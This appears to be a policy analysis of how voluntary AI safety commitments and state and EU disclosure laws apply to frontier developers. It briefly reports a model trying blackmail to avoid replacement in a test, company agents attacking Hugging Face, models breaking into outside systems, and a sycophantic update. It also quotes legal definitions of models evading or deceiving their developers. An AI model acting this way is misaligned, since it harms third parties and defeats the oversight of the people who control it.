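Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that the card contained very little about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google later published more detail.

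In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

Google's defence relies on distinguishing experimental releases from general ones. The White House commitments do not make this distinction, and in ordinary English a model that millions of people can use is public. But the commitments also set no date for publishing a report, so Google could say that it had missed no deadline. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card at the same time. The criticism may have contributed to this, as may a new California law that was then weeks from taking effect.

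xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. The timing could hardly have been worse, because the day before, xAI's chatbot had praised Hitler in posts on X. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly, among them Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. They had an obvious interest in a competitor's embarrassment, but they also knew what such a card normally contained and could explain what was missing. xAI published one on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

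xAI had never signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, in which companies also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with sharing more about its risk assessments than before and with adding numerical thresholds to its framework, although it covered few risks and did not explain what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. The improvement did not last, at least relative to other companies. By the following July xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

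Both companies eventually published their cards without a regulator's intervention, so public criticism has some effect. But it worked slowly, and people used each model for weeks without the information the card was supposed to give them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Google and xAI fulfilled their commitments late, and Anthropic removed one of its own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Many people in the field regarded this as the most serious voluntary promise any developer had made. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains it. Anthropic now says it would delay development in some circumstances, but not if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

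Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that testing had turned out to be less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that some of the security the old policy required might be impossible for any single company to achieve, and that governments had not adopted the binding rules it had hoped for when it wrote the first version.

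The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when a pause would hurt the company, which is most likely when rivals are close behind. Under the new policy, Anthropic has not promised to pause in that situation.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish more. The new policy introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals against which the company would grade itself. The August 2026 report resulted from this change. Readers may now be better informed about how dangerous Anthropic's models are, but people who relied on the company to stop have lost an assurance that reports cannot replace.

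The Seoul commitments allow a signatory to change its approach if it announces the change and gives its reasons, and Anthropic did both. But signatories also promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. Because Anthropic sets its own thresholds, it could say that it has not broken this promise.

According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

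### Disclosures that nobody required

AI companies have sometimes published unfavorable findings about their own models without being required to, which weakens the case against voluntary norms. OpenAI released a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the first White House commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The finding made headlines around the world for weeks. No US law required Anthropic to run the test or publish the result. System cards from 2026 are weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily, because California now requires some of their contents.

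Companies have also described their own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It published an account of how the agents had coordinated, which Nolan covered in early August, and a technical report later that month. It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, since Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, but most of the detail could only have come from OpenAI.

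Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. This is better evidence that the norm works, because no victim or journalist appears to have exposed the breaches first. But the tests went back to April, which shows that such information can be slow to come out.

The most ambitious offer came that September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also posted about the idea. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the offer and proposed specific terms. *Minimum Conditions* called for evaluators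 to have full editorial control and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Evaluators should not be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depended on their findings.

Anthropic has since made its first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, talk to staff, check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. An outsider given a finished model for ten working days, as METR was with Opus 5.5, can do little of this.

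It is unclear whether Accenture is independent enough. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work for now, though it would prefer the money to come eventually from the state or a pooled fund. The two companies were also already business partners, and announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition about other significant business. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic says that Accenture will not be its only evaluator and that it is talking to METR and other non-profit groups, which would use their own resources. Findings from an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic would be much easier to believe, provided the evaluator could publish unwelcome ones.

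### Why some promises hold

Whether outsiders can hold developers to a voluntary commitment depends largely on whether they can identify what is missing. When companies promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, outsiders could list those that had not done so. For another of the 2023 commitments, "empowering trust and safety teams", researchers would first have to invent a test. The promise to report on each new model falls between the two. Critics could see that Google and xAI had published no report, but they had no deadline to cite. Requiring the report on the day of release would have removed Google's best excuse without burdening a developer that had already finished its tests.

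Someone must also have the job of checking that developers keep their commitments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute was ready to test the models but could not insist on it. Under the Accord, each company will choose its own auditor and keep the findings, so the public will have to trust what the company says about the auditor and the findings. A company might be sued for making false claims about them, but only if someone found out the claims were false.

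Competition makes voluntary commitments harder to keep, because testing and writing take time that a company could spend getting a model out. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, calls the result a "race to the bottom" in an interview reproduced by Magzter, but the record is more mixed. Altman matched Amodei's offer on evaluators almost at once, and xAI's critics worked for its competitors. Companies seem willing to compete over safety when the promise is public and the sacrifice comes later. They have been less willing to give up time or a lead, whether by pausing development or, on a smaller scale, by holding a release until its card is finished.

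Signatories must also compete with firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Signatories can use this as an argument for backing out, as Anthropic's reasoning shows, and users of the non-signatories' models have no commitment to point to. Signing may not help users much either. Mistral signed in Seoul, missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and still had none that December.

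Poor disclosure matters more because customers do not seem to leave developers that withhold information. Experiments on disclosure suggest that people often fail to assume the worst when a company is silent, and the transparency scores are consistent with this. IBM earned a record score but has not become a leading supplier of chatbots, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues think that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

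Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers employ people to read documentation and can refuse to sign a contract until the developer provides it and answers their questions. They have little reason, however, to ask about harm to bystanders.

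## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

When the US government will buy only from companies that provide documentation, that condition works almost like a rule for any company that wants federal work. A voluntary standard can also gain legal force through a safe harbour, a negligence suit, the law against deceiving customers, or a regulator that adopts it.

### Government purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, with instructions for carrying out the order (Vought, 2025). The memorandum relies on the government's power to set the terms of its own contracts, so it binds agencies directly and binds companies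 only if they want to sell to those agencies.

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased or untruthful output, and a model, system or data card. An agency that needs more can request the methods and results of bias tests, the instructions in the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator.

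Vought also tells agencies to label these terms "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps an agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The label could also matter in a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a label alone does not make a term material.

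The memorandum is a weak tool for disclosing safety risks because its purpose is to check for bias. It notes that cards often describe risks and safeguards but does not say what a card must contain, so a vendor could supply one that omits self-harm. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. National security systems are exempt. When an agency buys through a reseller, how much it learns depends on the developer's willingness to help. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

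### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Ohio has offered companies a safe harbour for cybersecurity since 2018. A company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Texas's AI law offers much less. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

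Under the Texas AI bill, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this a carve-out for "self-discovery". But a company that discovers the violation through testing or a complaint gets the same protection without following any framework. The provision does not require a company to fix the fault or warn anyone to be protected.

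Texas gives companies little reason to follow NIST's profile. Most of the state's prohibitions on private companies require intent, and a company usually knows its own intentions without an internal review. The state also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, although the legislature could have limited that presumption to companies that followed a standard.

Another part of the Texas law may do more for disclosure. After a consumer complains of a violation, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's known limitations, performance measures and safeguards. NIST's draft only recommends that developers publish much of this information. In Texas, though, it goes to the attorney general rather than to users.

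Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a more substantial safe harbour. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. The state replaced the act before it took effect. The new version drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

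The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* spells out new documentation duties instead of referring to NIST for them. A developer must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, including known risks. It must also notify them of significant updates and keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. ArentFox Schiff reports that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

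These duties cover only systems that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The act does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

Texas and Colorado show the limits of safe harbours, which attract only companies that fear the liability a safe harbour protects against. Texas's prohibitions are so narrow that an ordinary developer has little to fear, and Colorado removed the duty of care that had made its defence valuable.

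### Industry custom in court

A voluntary standard can matter in court even if the defendant never adopted it. In a negligence case, other companies' practices are evidence of what care is reasonable. A published standard is a convenient record of good practice, particularly if most of the industry follows it.

But courts can require more of an industry than its own standards do. The leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), arose after two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. With working radios, the tugs would have received a storm warning in time to seek shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because radios were cheap, the danger was serious, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

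Under this reasoning, if an AI developer does not publish system cards and its competitors do, a plaintiff can use the difference as evidence of carelessness. Publishing as much as its competitors does not fully protect the developer, because a jury can still decide that they all should have published more.

The rules are less settled in strict liability cases. California's Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that evidence of industry custom may be admissible in a design defect case, depending on what a party uses it to prove. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was stricter in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), where a carpenter had fallen through a scaffold, and excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry standards.

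Custom also gives companies little guidance in advance, because a developer deciding whether to follow a standard has to guess how a jury will judge that choice years later.

### False claims about safety

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. States have similar laws.

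A company can make a voluntary standard enforceable by claiming to follow it. In January 2014 the FTC settled with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had claimed to be currently certified under a voluntary framework for handling Europeans' data when their certifications had lapsed. The FTC did not need to show that any of them had mishandled the data.

A false claim to conform to NIST's documentation standard could lead to the same kind of case. A true claim is more worrying, because a developer can conform while leaving the risk field empty, and customers who see NIST's name may assume that the developer has disclosed the known risks. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it creates a false impression, though the FTC would need to show that reasonable customers understood it that way.

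On 30 September 2026 a senior official told Reuters that the FTC was investigating the whole AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC could use the marketing and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

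On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. OpenAI says it will work constructively with the FTC. The investigation does not mean that either company broke the law, but Anthropic warned investors that it could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

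Even if the FTC proves deception, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can obtain an order against the practice and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. State attorneys general, several of whom are suing OpenAI, can often seek penalties for a first violation.

### Adoption by regulators

Since 1981, Congress has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of consumer goods, to rely on a voluntary industry standard instead of writing its own if following that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply.

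CPSC can also give part of a voluntary standard nearly the force of a rule. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had long required hand-held hair dryers to protect users from electrocution if the dryer fell into water. In 2011 CPSC declared dryers without this protection a substantial product hazard, which allowed it to seek recalls and helped the government stop unsafe imports. Most manufacturers already complied by then, so the declaration mainly affected the few that did not.

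Window blinds show the danger of deferring to industry. Blind cords can strangle small children, and manufacturers have had a voluntary standard on them since 1996. The standard began requiring ready-made blinds to be cordless or to have short or inaccessible cords only in 2018, and it still allowed accessible cords on custom-made blinds. CPSC issued a stricter rule for custom blinds in 2022. The manufacturers' association challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2023, partly because it found fault with CPSC's cost-benefit analysis.

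The European Union gives some voluntary standards a more definite legal effect. The European Commission asks a standards organisation to write a standard that supports a law, then lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow such a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. They may comply in another way, but this can cost more. A toy maker that follows harmonised standards for every relevant requirement can certify its own toys, while one that departs from them must have an independent body examine the design.

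The AI Act uses the same system, but the standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. They missed the deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted emergency measures, including skipping a final vote on some drafts, to try to have the standards ready by late 2026.

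Companies complained that they could not prepare for the law without the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and a main reason it gave was that the standards, though voluntary, were late.

### A developer that ignores NIST's draft

Suppose the developer of Wren, the hypothetical chatbot that sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms when calculating a child's dose, ignores AI 300-1, publishes nothing about the mistake, and never claims to follow any standard.

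| Route | Would it reach Wren's developer? |
|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Only if it wants federal customers, and a card in any format would probably do |
| Texas's safe harbour | No, because AI 300-1 is a documentation template, not a framework for managing risk |
| Colorado's new act | No, unless the developer offers Wren for decisions that the act covers |
| Industry custom | Possibly, if a child is hurt and the parents sue |
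| Deception law | Only if the developer misleads customers in some other way |
| Consumer-product law | Probably not, since Congress wrote it for physical goods |
| EU harmonised standards | Not unless European bodies adopt NIST's text and the Commission lists it |

Negligence law is the most likely to apply to this developer. The parents of an injured child could cite NIST's recommendation that developers disclose limits that users would not expect. The developer would reply that the document is only a draft and that developers do not customarily follow it. The parents would have a good answer in *The T.J. Hooper*, because adding a sentence about pounds and kilograms would have taken almost no effort and the danger was serious. They would still have to show that the warning would have reached them, which is doubtful if the developer had put it in a technical document that parents rarely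 open.

Deception law becomes relevant once the developer markets Wren. If the developer advertises Wren as a reliable guide to children's medicines, its own dosing test is strong evidence against the developer. The advertisement itself would be misleading, so the developer's silence about NIST would no longer matter.

None of these routes requires Wren's developer to complete NIST's template before anyone is hurt. A future statute or contract could, but only if it named the template or required the same facts.

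### When lawmakers should rely on a standard

Engineers can settle details that legislators would struggle to put in a statute, such as how to report a test run with some filters on and others off. Companies also know which measurements are practical. A standard based on this knowledge may be cheaper to follow and harder to evade than a vague legal duty to be transparent.

Speed is a weaker argument for relying on standards. Standards organisations can revise a document without waiting for a legislature, but the European AI standards missed their deadline, and window-blind manufacturers took more than twenty years to remove accessible cords from ready-made products. NIST's documentation draft still has to go through two committees.

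Companies also have more reason than most consumer groups to pay for experts to attend years of meetings. Their influence is not always harmful, since the hair-dryer standard saved lives, but when a law relies on a standard, the people who draft the standard gain some control over the law. Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so if NIST weakened the profile, Texas companies could qualify for protection by doing less, without any vote in Texas.

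The greatest danger is rewarding conformity to a standard that requires very little. If a state protected every developer that conformed to AI 300-1 as drafted, Wren's developer could publish a document that omitted the dosing mistake and then cite that document in its defense against the parents, leaving the family worse off than if NIST had written nothing.

Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only developers that disclose their known serious risks, even if the standard doesn't require it. They could also let conformity create a presumption of reasonable care rather than a complete defence. The parents could then rebut the presumption with the developer's own test results.

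## What AI disclosure laws require

California, New York and Illinois passed disclosure laws before a standard was finished. Each state requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give more information to a regulator and less to the public. Lawmakers designed all four laws mainly to address disasters, so they don't cover most of the harm an ordinary chatbot user might suffer.

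California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have followed it closely. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit.

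| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
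| What the public gets | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content, and sometimes summaries of safety documents |
| What only authorities get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Technical documentation, full safety reports and incident reports |
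| Deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to disclose in the three states

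Most definitions in the state laws are almost identical. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

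A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items describes the model's risks. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own framework. Either company can publish this information in a system card.

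The start-up must report serious incidents too. But the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, so if the start-up publishes nothing, it breaks the law without risking the $1 million fine.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's has no such limit. A developer that sells nationwide will usually have to comply with both. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register before operating a frontier model in the state, name their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

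### What stays confidential

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its response to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

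The transparency report is due by the day the developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such deadline. Under the state laws, deploying means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under this definition, Google probably could not have justified the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental.

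Developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes for months before releasing them. They must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months, and the public does not see these summaries. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

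A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. This description is close to the "details withheld" answer that NIST's template lacks. An investigator can later ask for the full version, but a reader can't tell whether a claimed trade secret is really one.

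### What counts as a catastrophe

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
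- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws do not cover risks posed by information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, model weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The third is loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The fourth requires no injury. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows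 a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions that the bill's author made to its opponents. One was to limit some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Thieves can therefore copy a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody has been hurt. A regulator would surely rather know before then, while it might still be possible to prevent the injury.

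### The European rules

The AI Act has two levels of duty. The first, in Article 53, applies to nearly every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three main duties: to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The regulator, the AI Office, can request the documentation. The developer must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Act exempts some open-source models from parts of Article 53. The three state laws contain no similar duty to inform business customers.

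Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the term covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. These include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The harm need not involve 50 victims or come from a single incident. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* quotes the Act.

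Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, filled in the details in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report describing the risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI (2025). It has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

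Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the duties behind it, according to *Article 55*, a commentary on the provision. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

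The European fine is also much larger for a big company. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation.

### Flattery, dependence and bad medical advice

The state laws would have required OpenAI to tell ChatGPT's users little about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o had been big enough to count as a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to publish a new transparency report only if the update "substantially modified" the model, and each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides that. The report would have had to cover weapons, autonomous crime and escape from human control, but not sycophancy.

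The same is true of emotional dependence. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, over 10,000 times the statutes' threshold of 50 people. But any harm to those users did not come from a single incident, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is not building a weapon, committing one of the listed crimes or escaping its developer's control. For similar reasons, the developer of the hypothetical chatbot Wren could legally keep the chatbot's dosing error secret in all three states.

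These laws also offer little protection to an employee who wants to raise such a problem. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the attorney general, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The bill's author dropped contractors from this protection. Someone on OpenAI's Model Behavior team who was worried about flattery would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

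Defenders of this narrow scope usually argue that mass-casualty events need their own law because no lawsuit can repair them. The governor's expert group had advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. This is a good argument for covering bioweapons, but it doesn't obviously exclude emotional dependence, since a chatbot can tell a lonely teenager that it understands him and a search engine doesn't.

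The EU goes further. Under the Code, serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to mental or physical health that a model directly or indirectly led to. A developer could therefore have to report a user's suicide if it found, or had good reason to suspect, that its model played a part. Article 53 might also require Wren's developer to tell its business customers about the dosing error, as a limitation of the model.

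American states have mostly dealt with these harms in separate laws. ZwillGen (2025) describes companion chatbots and mental health treatment as distinct subjects of state legislation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Their operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, tell users the chatbot is not human if they might otherwise be misled, and warn that it may not suit some minors. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue, whereas none of the three frontier laws gives users a right to sue over breaches of its disclosure duties.

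Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. California's AB 489 forbids developers to imply that a chatbot's medical advice comes from a licensed clinician.

These laws cover people whom the frontier laws don't, but they mostly require fixed notices and procedures. No operator has to publish how often its chatbot encourages a delusion or gets a dose wrong, and a parent can't work out either figure from a count of crisis referrals. Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a child protection plan and report safety incidents, but the legislature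 passed SB 315 instead.

### An injury after a theft of model weights

Suppose thieves copy a large developer's model weights and use the model to sabotage machinery at a factory, where a worker is hurt. The developer first learns of the theft at 9 a.m. on 4 January 2027, when it establishes that the stolen model was involved.

California allows 15 days from the discovery, so the developer has until 19 January to report to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, which end at 9 a.m. on 7 January. The same 72-hour deadline applies in Illinois, because SB 315's incident rule has no delayed start and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

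The AI Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting, but the Code does. According to BCLP, the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first European report is due on 9 January. The limit is 15 days if the incident involves only serious harm to a person's health, 10 days for a death, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Until the matter is resolved, the developer must send updates every four weeks, the first by 6 February if it filed the initial report on the last permitted day. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

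If the thieves still control the machinery and could hurt someone else at any moment, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, in this case by 9 a.m. on 5 January. The ordinary reports are still due.

If the developer had noticed the theft on 20 December, before anyone was hurt, the Code would have required it to report the breach by 25 December. The three states would have required nothing until the worker was injured.

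When each deadline starts matters as much as its length. General Motors could stall because its five days began only when someone "determined" that a defect existed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this by counting from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. If the police had given the developer strong evidence on 2 January, its Illinois deadline would have been 5 January, whatever its own investigators had concluded by then. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to a determination "or" a reasonable belief, so a slow developer might try to rely on whichever comes later. California counts from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word.

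A report filed after three days will contain little. The states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and they let developers correct the report later. European authorities eventually expect much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* finds the Code unclear about exactly when an incident is reportable.

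None of these four regimes requires the developer to tell its customers about the theft. Californians might see it counted in an anonymised total in January 2028.

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, and makes a breach of that framework a violation of state law. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company promises to test every model for bioweapons risk and skips the test, but may have nothing to enforce if the company never made that promise.

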